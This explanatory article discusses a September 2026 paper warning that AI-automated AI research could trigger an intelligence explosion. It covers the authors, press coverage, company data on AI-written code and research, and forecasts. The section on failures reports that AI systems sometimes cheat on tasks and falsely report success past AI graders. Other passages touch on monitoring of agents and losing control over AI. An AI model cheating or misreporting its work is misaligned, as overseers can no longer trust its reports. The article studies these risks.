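# The September 2026 warning by AI pioneers that AI research by AI could set off an intelligence explosion

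## What was the warning, and who gave it?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems take over so much of the work of improving AI that years of progress happen within months or less. On 28 September 2026, 22 researchers published a short paper on this possibility, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026; "R&D" is research and development). They argued that the companies building AI are well on the way to automating their own research, that this might set off an explosion, and that governments should prepare beforehand because there may be no time once it starts. The researchers include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop the methods on which present-day AI runs, and the chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

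The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy (CASP), at the University of Cambridge, published the paper. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation where the first author works, put up a summary page with the same title (2026) on the same day. The full text is also on the preprint server arXiv. The argument fills eight pages and is followed by 92 references, a mathematical supplement and 16 notes. Some of the more important qualifications are in the notes. The authors collected measurements from companies and other researchers, added a short calculation and drew conclusions for policy, but ran no experiments for the paper.

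Senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft put their names to the paper, but they wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*, a report for the technology site The Next Web. The paper therefore commits none of the three companies to anything.

### The authors

Alan Chan of GovAI and Sören Mindermann of CASP are the lead authors. Three of their co-authors have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hinton and Bengio won the 2018 award for their work on neural networks, and Hinton later shared a Nobel Prize in Physics. Andrew Barto shared the 2024 award for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and reward. Companies now rely heavily on this technique to train AI systems in mathematics and coding.

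Four authors hold senior posts at companies that develop AI. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Dawn Song lists only the University of California, Berkeley, as an affiliation, but is also Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan noted. The economist Anton Korinek, of the University of Virginia, lists Anthropic as a second affiliation.

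| Group | Authors, with the affiliations they give |
|---|---|
| Lead authors | Alan Chan (GovAI); Sören Mindermann (CASP) |
| Turing Award winners | Geoffrey Hinton (Toronto, Vector Institute); Yoshua Bengio (Mila, Montréal, LawZero); Andrew Barto (Massachusetts Amherst) |
| Senior company scientists and executives | Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI); Jack Clark (Anthropic); Eric Horvitz (Microsoft); Dawn Song (Berkeley) |
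| Economics, philosophy and law | Anton Korinek (Virginia, Anthropic); Hilary Greaves (Oxford); Christoph Winter (CASP, Institute for Law & AI) |
| University AI researchers | Jeff Clune (British Columbia, Vector Institute); Sheila McIlraith (Toronto, Vector Institute); Philip Torr (Oxford); Thore Graepel (University College London) |
| AI policy and strategy | Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation); Sam Manning (GovAI, Foundation for American Innovation); Tom Davidson (Forethought); Daniel Eth (AI Policy Institute); Girish Sastry (Guidelight); Ben Bariach (Oxford) |

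Chan and colleagues were, to a fair extent, summarising for policymakers a literature they had helped to write. Some of the less famous among them did earlier work that the argument relies on. Eth and Davidson asked in 2025 whether automated research could cause an intelligence explosion through software alone. Davidson and Korinek, with two colleagues, modelled how advances in one field of research feed advances in another. Clune helped to build an automated pipeline that produced a paper that passed review at a machine-learning workshop, and Clark co-wrote Anthropic's June 2026 account of its own automation.

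### What the terms mean

The paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, driven by AI itself. The authors contrast this with the last few years, in which they see rapid but largely steady progress. A run of impressive new models would not count unless the rate of improvement jumped. They admit in a note that they have no precise way to measure an explosion and leave the problem to later work. This is a real gap, because the paper asks governments to watch for the start of one.

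Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process that would cause an intelligence explosion. Fortune (2026) described it as AI doing a substantial share of the design and training of its successors, and Der Spiegel (2026) described it as improvement in a loop. Chan and colleagues prefer the term "recursive feedback loop".

AI research by AI could create a feedback loop without causing an intelligence explosion. Engineers have long used better chips to run better chip-design tools, for example, and that loop produced steady progress. A loop speeds up only if each round of improvement adds enough research capacity to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next round. The paper also borrows the term "self-sustaining acceleration" from a July 2026 study by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. It refers to an intermediate point at which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth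 in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. The paper treats reaching this point as a necessary condition for the kind of explosion it describes.

That kind of explosion is *software-driven*. Developers can improve AI through hardware, by getting more or better chips, or through software, which covers nearly everything else, including algorithms, code, training data, cheaper ways to run a model, and better management of research. In a software-driven explosion, all the acceleration comes from software, while the stock of compute (computing hardware and the processing time it provides) stays roughly constant.

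The authors focus on software for two reasons. AI systems are improving quickly at the research that produces software advances, and a company can set a better model to work on its successor almost at once, whereas chip factories and data centres take years to build. This focus also makes their claim harder to establish, because it excludes any help from extra chips. They add that AI-driven advances in hardware would make an explosion even more likely.

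### The argument in outline

The case that Chan and colleagues make runs as follows.

1. AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. They write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, and they complete a growing share of research tasks with little supervision.
2. Companies are on track to automate most of this research within a few years, and possibly all of it. The work is digital, success is often easy to measure, and the company that automates first gains a large advantage over its rivals.
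3. Once AI systems match expert researchers, a company can run enormous numbers of them. At running costs like today's, a single leading developer has enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.
4. This workforce builds better AI systems, which make the workforce larger and more capable still. Several things push the other way: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks may resist automation, and long training runs take the time they take. The evidence is preliminary and mixed, but it suggests that the loop could overcome these frictions.
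5. An explosion would bring benefits such as medical cures forward by years or decades. It could also outpace society's ability to adapt, cost people their control over AI systems, and let whoever held the best systems escape the checks that now limit power.
6. Governments make policy more slowly than an explosion would unfold, so they need to prepare in advance. The authors ask for better knowledge of what happens inside the companies, for ways to slow or steer the process, and for plans to cope with its effects.

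The evidence for these claims is uneven. Companies have measured how much of their code AI writes. The forecast of near-complete automation extends recent trends, and the authors call some of the extrapolations tentative. They calculated the figure of millions of researchers by dividing the amount of text that a company's machines can generate in a day by the amount that a model produces on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. The feedback loop depends on an economic model and on estimates from historical data, and it is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Someone could accept the claims about automation and the size of the AI workforce and still expect progress to stall for lack of compute.

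The paper is more confident about automation than about an intelligence explosion. The abstract says without qualification that AI systems are "on track" to automate most AI research, but the paper says only that automation *could* trigger an explosion, or might do so soon. Its best-known figure, a year's progress at today's pace in about five weeks, depends on full automation, no other bottleneck appearing, and research effort continuing to pay off as well as it has in the past.

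The authors argue that a serious possibility of an intelligence explosion is reason enough to prepare, even if one is not probable, because the stakes are very high and the time to act may be short. They already grant that an explosion is uncertain, so pointing this out does not rebut their argument. To reject the policy conclusion, an opponent would have to show that an explosion is close to impossible, that it would do little harm, or that the drawbacks of preparing outweigh the benefits. The authors raise a version of the last objection themselves when they warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers to hold back every developer except a favoured one.

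### An old idea and what changed

In a 1951 talk, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", Alan Turing said he expected that machines, once they began to think, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965, I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how this could happen and coined the term "intelligence explosion". He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow.

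Chan and colleagues cite both, but while Good's explosion starts with a machine cleverer than every human being, theirs can start with systems that are only as good as expert AI researchers, because a company can copy them by the million. They also centre their mathematics on a possibility that Good doesn't address in his brief argument, that each better machine is harder to design than the last. This is one reason they write that an explosion "could" happen, whereas Good had no doubt.

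Several of them had already issued a joint warning in May 2024, when the journal *Science* published "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by Bengio, Hinton and 23 others. The University of Oxford (2024) described it as the first time that such a large and international group of experts had agreed on priorities for policymakers. The priorities included fast-acting, well-funded institutions to oversee AI. Seven of the 25 also signed the 2026 paper: Bengio, Hinton, Song, Clune, McIlraith, Torr and Mindermann.

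The 2024 paper, published in *Science*, covered the extreme risks of advanced AI in general. The 2026 paper cites it for many of the same dangers but concentrates on the automation of AI research, which could make all of them arrive sooner. The 2024 authors were academics from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere. The 2026 authors include senior people from the companies automating AI research, and none has a Chinese affiliation, although they did obtain a Chinese translation.

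Other joint statements came in between. Hinton and Bengio signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The letter drew more than 1,500 signatures, according to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Pachocki and Clark signed it, as Communicate Online reported in *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. The September paper is closer to the employees' statement than to the call for a ban, because its authors want governments to be able to constrain an intelligence explosion and count delayed progress among the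 drawbacks.

The biggest change by 2026 was in the evidence. Good and Turing could only speculate about machines that design machines, but by the time Chan and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing figures on how much of their research AI was doing. The leading companies were also investing more, as a fraction of US GDP, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. In a post on 3 October, Hinton said that the idea was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Dong (董) reported the post for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

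### The month of the warning

The paper appeared when public alarm about AI was already high. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). A week later Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his counterpart at OpenAI were calling for a general slowdown, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed the fears.

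Some of the paper's authors had also given their own warnings. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that racing ahead regardless of the consequences seems absurd to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction was not an unreasonable estimate, as Semafor reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Bengio told the news agency AFP that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, in an interview The Korea Times published as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

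The paper is more restrained than these remarks. It mentions extinction once, as the extreme end of a range of outcomes, and gives no probability for either extinction or an intelligence explosion.

### How the press reported it

Reporters mostly got the contents right but were less careful about the conditions. In *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, an Axios report of 28 September, Olson (2026) attributed to the authors the claim that AI models able to automate their own improvement *will* create an intelligence explosion, but the authors wrote that such models *could*. Olson corrected this further down, under "Reality check", by reporting that the authors consider an explosion far from certain and listing the obstacles they name.

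An alternative Axios headline made a more serious error. It said the window for action would close if AI "begins improving itself", but the paper says the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins. The authors say AI systems already help to build their successors, so the headline implies that the window might already be closing. Stan, writing later the same day, kept the word "could".

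Other reports also omitted or changed some of the authors' qualifications. The Greek outlet Enikos, in *«Νονοί» της ΑΙ προειδοποιούν για ανεξέλεγκτη «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), explained recursive self-improvement as AI improving itself without human intervention. That is stricter than the authors' account, in which the feedback loop strengthens gradually as AI takes over a larger share of the tasks. In South Korea, Jeong (정) (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*, reported the researchers' view that AI could automate most months-long research projects within two years, but did not mention that the extrapolation is tentative. Dong (董) gave the assumptions behind the five-week figure in the article but not in its headline. Dong also credited the authors with stressing that an AI researcher's real test is to string dozens of steps together, a point they do not make.

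GovAI, one of the institutions behind the paper, used stronger wording in its summary than the paper does. The summary warns that "superintelligent" systems might irreversibly escape human control. The paper calls these systems "superhuman" and notes that they may be superhuman in some fields and not in others. It also suggests that policymakers consider limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, which the summary calls a "speed limit".

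The paper does not use the word "godfathers", which many readers will associate with the story, and Olson wrote of "pioneers". Semafor had already used the nickname on 10 September, when it called Hinton one of the three so-called godfathers of AI. The third, Yann LeCun, is not an author. The nickname had appeared in coverage of the paper by the evening of 28 September, when Enikos put it in a headline and credited the Guardian for parts of the story.

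The next morning the Romanian site HotNews.ro published Jucan (2026), *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. Its opening is almost the same as the Greek one, saying that two of the so-called godfathers of modern AI, together with senior executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, warn governments to prepare. Two reporters are unlikely to have written that sentence independently, so both probably took it from the Guardian. Dong's (董) headline mentioned only one of the 22 authors, announcing the first paper on recursive self-improvement by "AI godfather" Hinton.

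## How much AI research do AI systems already do?

Chan and colleagues claim that AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. They cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about their own staff, results on standard tests, and a few projects that AI systems carried out largely by themselves. Most of these numbers are rising fast, but they measure quite different things, and the most quoted, the share of code written by AI, is among the least informative about research.

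### The share of code

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved and added to its shared codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026). The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Claude Code is an agent, which means the model runs code itself and works through a task in many steps. Earlier chatbots only suggested snippets for an engineer to copy.

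The 80% figure probably understates the share of lines of code that machines write, because it covers only code that went into production and that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Some of the remainder came from other automatic tools, and the company's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, a new Claude model, as they would have without any AI.

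Even four times may be too high. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat smaller, partly because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own, reviewed a different staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, also questions the fourfold figure. Its author guesses that researchers working five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress, so a real fourfold gain would be a reason to expect very powerful AI much sooner.

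### Why a share of code is not a share of research

Coding is only one part of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides research into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and datasets, running the training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. A count of merged lines of code covers only part of the building phase, so an AI system could write all of a company's code while people still chose every question and interpreted every result.

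Faster coding also speeds up the whole job by less than it speeds up the coding, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If coding is half the work, making it ten times as fast makes the whole job only about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace. Review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

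Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, applied this kind of reasoning to the eightfold rise in code. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every finished project needs both kinds of work in a fixed proportion. Then faster coding can at most double their output and the amount of code that goes into it, so it cannot explain an eightfold rise by itself. Either AI has also sped up the rest of their work, or much of the new code is code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

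Some evidence suggests that people use AI to write extra, less valuable code. In an August 2025 survey, Anthropic staff reported that 27% of their work with Claude consisted of tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as nice-to-have tools. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But no company would have put a person on that job for four years, so Anthropic gained a more reliable system, not four years of research. According to an earlier post on the Redwood Research blog, even if AI writes 90% of the code, engineers may be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

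People disagree about the quality of AI-written code. Many Anthropic employees believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though Anthropic admits that there is no full consensus. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* argues that AI-written code is generally sloppier and less reliable than human code, and that it is now more common for no person or AI system to understand how a piece of code fits into the larger system. The essay adds that this matters less in research than elsewhere, since many experiments are small and self-contained.

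### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic published a more direct measure in September 2026, which starts from research tasks and records who did them. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, by Favaro and Phillie Wright, includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index sorts work into levels, which Park (박) (2026) explained to Korean programmers in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. People and Claude collaborate at level 3, Claude leads at level 4, and Claude works with full autonomy at level 5.

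In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4 and none was at level 5. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, so collaboration was still by far the most common arrangement. Chan and colleagues report that the level 4 share was 1% in March. They describe the 26% as work that AI systems completed "autonomously" with only high-level human supervision. That wording is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean level 5.

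A jump from 1% to 26% in five months is remarkable, and it is much better evidence for the paper than the share of code. But there is no sharp line between collaborating on a task and leading it, and a modest gain in reliability could move many tasks from the first category to the second at once. An AI model also does the grading. Park (박) notes that an outside check would need a method common to all companies, and someone independent, or another company's model, to test the grader. Clark, one of the paper's 22 authors, set the direction of the research behind the index, so this evidence is not independent of the paper.

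Other figures that Anthropic released alongside the index give an idea of what high-level supervision means in practice. About 30,000 agents were active at once on its most heavily used internal platform. Automatic monitors covered all the agent activity that Anthropic counted and blocked 0.002% of it. People reviewed about 50 cases a week, so most of this work happens without a person watching. During one week in July, safety research received 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the part that went to AI-led research.

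Outsiders have examined such data in depth only once. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, but it is unclear how far this holds for more complex work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot retrace most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions.

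### What OpenAI counts

OpenAI uses different units, so its figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. On 6 September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

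By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Time agents spend on failed work counts as much as time they spend on successful work.

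OpenAI's other figures are consistent with people directing the research and agents carrying it out. High-level planning made up a minimal part of the agents' output. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began tracking this in January 2025, although the company's compute had also grown substantially. Fewer researchers asked colleagues for technical help, and one team stopped holding regular sessions to fix other people's experiments because attendance had dropped.

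Agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several lengths. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the *successful* tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out cases with uncertain outcomes, which might have raised or lowered the measured success rate.

Even so, these figures are more informative about research than the agents' running time, because they come from tasks that researchers wanted done. They also show a limit of the "research intern", since an agent that can take on several days' work still needs a person readily available.

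### Projects that AI systems carried out

The automated pipeline that Clune helped to build generated the research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote the paper that passed workshop review, as Lu, Clune and colleagues reported in *Nature* in March 2026. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, and concede in a note that a conference's workshops can have somewhat laxer standards than its main track. The pipeline shows that an AI system can complete every stage of a small project, which is easier than producing results that other researchers will use.

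A safety experiment that Wen and colleagues reported in April 2026 is more impressive. They gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of how a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, if it can at all. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the portion of the gap that a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers.

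Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. According to Anthropic, the agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. If the two humans worked ordinary 40-hour weeks, the agents worked about ten times as many hours, but their compute cost less than $25 an hour.

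This result has two important limits. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so the agents always had a standard for judging their results. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The paper cites the experiment as a case in which AI systems "produced better solutions" than human experts, but mentions neither limit.

Anthropic also gives each new Claude model the same program, which trains a small AI model, and asks for the fastest version that still passes the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting program is, so it does not carry over to real training runs. Models and people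 can still be fairly compared on the same program, and the models are well ahead in this narrow kind of optimisation.

Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had chosen badly and set off on a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the human or the model had chosen better. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. At 127 other moments, when the human's choice had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Chan and colleagues cite the test as evidence that AI systems predict "in some situations" more accurately than experts which steps are worth taking, but those situations were ones in which the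 expert had chosen badly.

### Time horizons and the mid-2028 forecast

Company figures describe the last year or two. To look ahead, the paper relies on METR's *time horizon*. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people take to do them. It then tests an AI system on the same tasks and finds the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. A time horizon of four hours means the system has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person four hours. The four hours refer to the person's working time, and the system may well finish sooner.

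In March 2024 the horizon of Claude Opus 3 was about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. Anthropic reported that METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for Mythos Preview. The model was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks, which is also where the forecast starts.

Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest AI will automate research projects lasting "several months" by mid-2028. According to a note in the paper, the time horizon, or the length of tasks AI can complete, at first doubled about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. At the faster rate, it would double eight times in two years, from 16 hours in mid-2026 to about 4,100 hours in mid-2028, or two years of full-time work. The paper's forecast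 is therefore much more cautious than its own doubling time implies.

Other estimates of the doubling time are longer. Anthropic puts the recent figure at about four months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the METR trend sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five, but its data predate the models of 2026. The table applies each rate from a starting point of 16 hours in mid-2026 and counts a working week as 40 hours.

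| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon in mid-2028 | Horizon reaches three months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 256-fold | about 2 years | autumn 2027 |
| 4 months | 64-fold | about 6 months | early 2028 |
| 5 months | 28-fold | under 3 months | mid-2028 |
| 7 months | 11-fold | about 1 month | mid-2029 |

The choice of doubling time changes the projected horizon in mid-2028 by a factor of more than 20, but it changes the date when AI systems could complete three-month projects by less than two years. Even with a seven-month doubling time, which disregards the recent acceleration, they could do so by mid-2029. The forecast therefore depends less on the exact doubling time than on whether steady doubling continues.

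The fastest rate may not last, though three models from one company are weak evidence. From Opus 3 to Sonnet 3.7, the horizon grew about 22-fold in a year, doubling every 2.7 months. From Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.6, it grew eightfold, doubling every four months. The three-month average since 2024 depends heavily on that first year.

The required success rate makes a bigger difference. Few managers would hand over a three-month project with a 50% chance of success. METR's horizon for Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours at that rate to 1 hour 10 minutes if the model has to succeed 80% of the time. The 80% trend has the same shape, so one can extend it the same way. From February 2026 to June 2028, doubling every three months takes 1 hour 10 minutes to about four and a half months of work. Doubling every four months gives a little under a month, and doubling every seven months gives two or three days.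 At an 80% success rate, "months-long projects by mid-2028" holds only if the fastest rate continues.

*When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks (standard tests), is not enough to forecast how automated AI research will develop. That seems right for precise dates, but it is reasonable to read the forecast as a range from late 2027 to well beyond 2029.

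### Failures, and the gap between tests and work

The paper concedes that today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done, and that they can't complete some tasks at all. GPT-6, for instance, fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Misreporting is a particular problem for measuring automation, because if an agent falsely reports success and the AI model grading its work misses this, the failure is counted as a success.

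Benchmarks have a related weakness. SWE-bench gives a model a real codebase and bug report, and counts the task as solved if the model's change passes the project's own tests. Scores rose from the low single digits to nearly perfect in two years. In March 2026 Whitfill and colleagues published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change, and "main" is the official version of the code. Chan and colleagues cite the study to show that success on benchmarks doesn't always make real work more productive. Tests check that the code runs properly, but the people who maintain a project also have to read the change, fit it into the rest of the code and keep it working afterwards.

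Success rates on CORE-Bench, which asks a model to rerun the code behind a published study and confirm its results, also rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is a useful research skill, but the model starts with a finished study and is given the expected answer.

OpenAI's figures point to a similar gap in research. On METR's tests, Mythos Preview working alone succeeded half the time on tasks of a certain length, called its horizon, which was at least 16 hours. At OpenAI, a person had stepped in on most of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. The comparison is rough because the companies differ and a researcher may step in to save time on a task the agent would have finished anyway. It also doesn't show how large the gap is. If, for illustration, the horizon for real research were a quarter of the horizon on tests and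 both grew at the same rate, research would lag by two doublings. That would delay the forecast by six months if the horizon doubles every three months, and by 14 months if it doubles every seven.

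## How could automated research speed itself up, and how fast?

Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. A better system can enlarge the workforce by doing more kinds of work faster, or by using less computing power so that the same machines can run more copies. Eth and Davidson (2025) set out the framework eighteen months earlier in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

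Chip design also has a feedback loop, but a better design tool can save at most the time its part of the job used to take, because people still do the rest. Chan and colleagues think AI research may be different because AI systems could take over a growing share of the tasks, so that each software advance speeds up a larger part of the work on the next one.

By Amdahl's law, the speedup depends heavily on the share of research that AI automates. If AI does 95% of the work instantly, research can go twenty times as fast, because people can spend all their time on the remaining 5%. With full automation, human labour no longer limits the speedup.

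From then on, as AI gets cheaper, the same budget can run more AI researchers. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In most cases, better chips explain only part of the drop. At those rates, the AI workforce would grow a hundredfold in between eight months and two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

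The warning argues that a bigger workforce would matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's human researchers were ten times fewer or slower. That slowdown is plausible, but it doesn't show that adding researchers would produce a comparable speedup. The hundredth person on a problem usually adds less than the tenth, so losing nine-tenths of the staff could do far more harm than a tenfold increase would do good.

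### How many researchers could a company run?

Language models read and write text in *tokens*. A token can be a word, part of a word or a character such as a comma. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and the authors count that as one day of a researcher's work:

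10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million. The second number could easily be ten times too high or too low, so the authors give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The "at least millions" in the main text is the bottom of this range.

Chan and colleagues took the method from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 essay that measured a day's work in two ways. The first assumes that people think at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's computers equal to 80 million workers. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take a person an hour. It used between 100,000 and a million, which would make the computers equal to only 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 7 million, with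 a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The low end of that interval is a fifth of the lowest figure that Chan and colleagues give.

The 500,000-token figure is the weakest number because it measures how much the models wrote, and writing for eight hours is different from doing eight hours of expert work. Eth and Davidson noted that AI systems could beat human experts on some research tasks when both had two hours, but that people did better when both had more time. A full day of expert work might therefore have taken the models many more tokens, if they could have done it at all.

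The estimate also assumes that a system as good as an expert will cost about as much to run as today's systems, but the first ones could cost far more. Companies can already improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer, and Eth and Davidson consider a case in which an AI system needs thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect such costs to fall within months or a few years, but until then the copies would do the work of far fewer than millions of people.

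The ten trillion tokens are OpenAI's whole capacity for running models, and the company now uses much of it to serve customers. It would have to switch off ChatGPT to run all 20 million automated researchers.

None of this much weakens the claim that the automated workforce would be larger than the human one. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies employ around 10,000 people in total, and even its lowest figure for the automated workforce at OpenAI alone is forty times that. The claim would fail only if a day of expert research took about a thousand times as many tokens as the authors assume. It is much less certain how much faster millions of automated researchers would make progress.

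### When a loop speeds up, and when it fizzles

Research gets harder as it goes on, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more people. Economists call this *diminishing returns*.

Eth and Davidson imagine a laboratory where research gets harder as the number of AI researchers grows. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same computers can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

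Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and the third takes four and a half. Two researchers finish the second in a month and a half, and four finish the third in just over a month. Research still gets harder, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. At the break-even point, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, so every doubling takes the same amount of time.

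The *returns to research effort*, or *r*, is the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if *r* is below 1.

An *r* below 1 would rule out a lasting acceleration, but governments might still face fast progress for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With an *r* of 0.7, AI software would then become about thirty times better within a year. They roughly estimate that this is comparable to what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software and hardware together.

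### The growth model

Chan and colleagues express the same contest as an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

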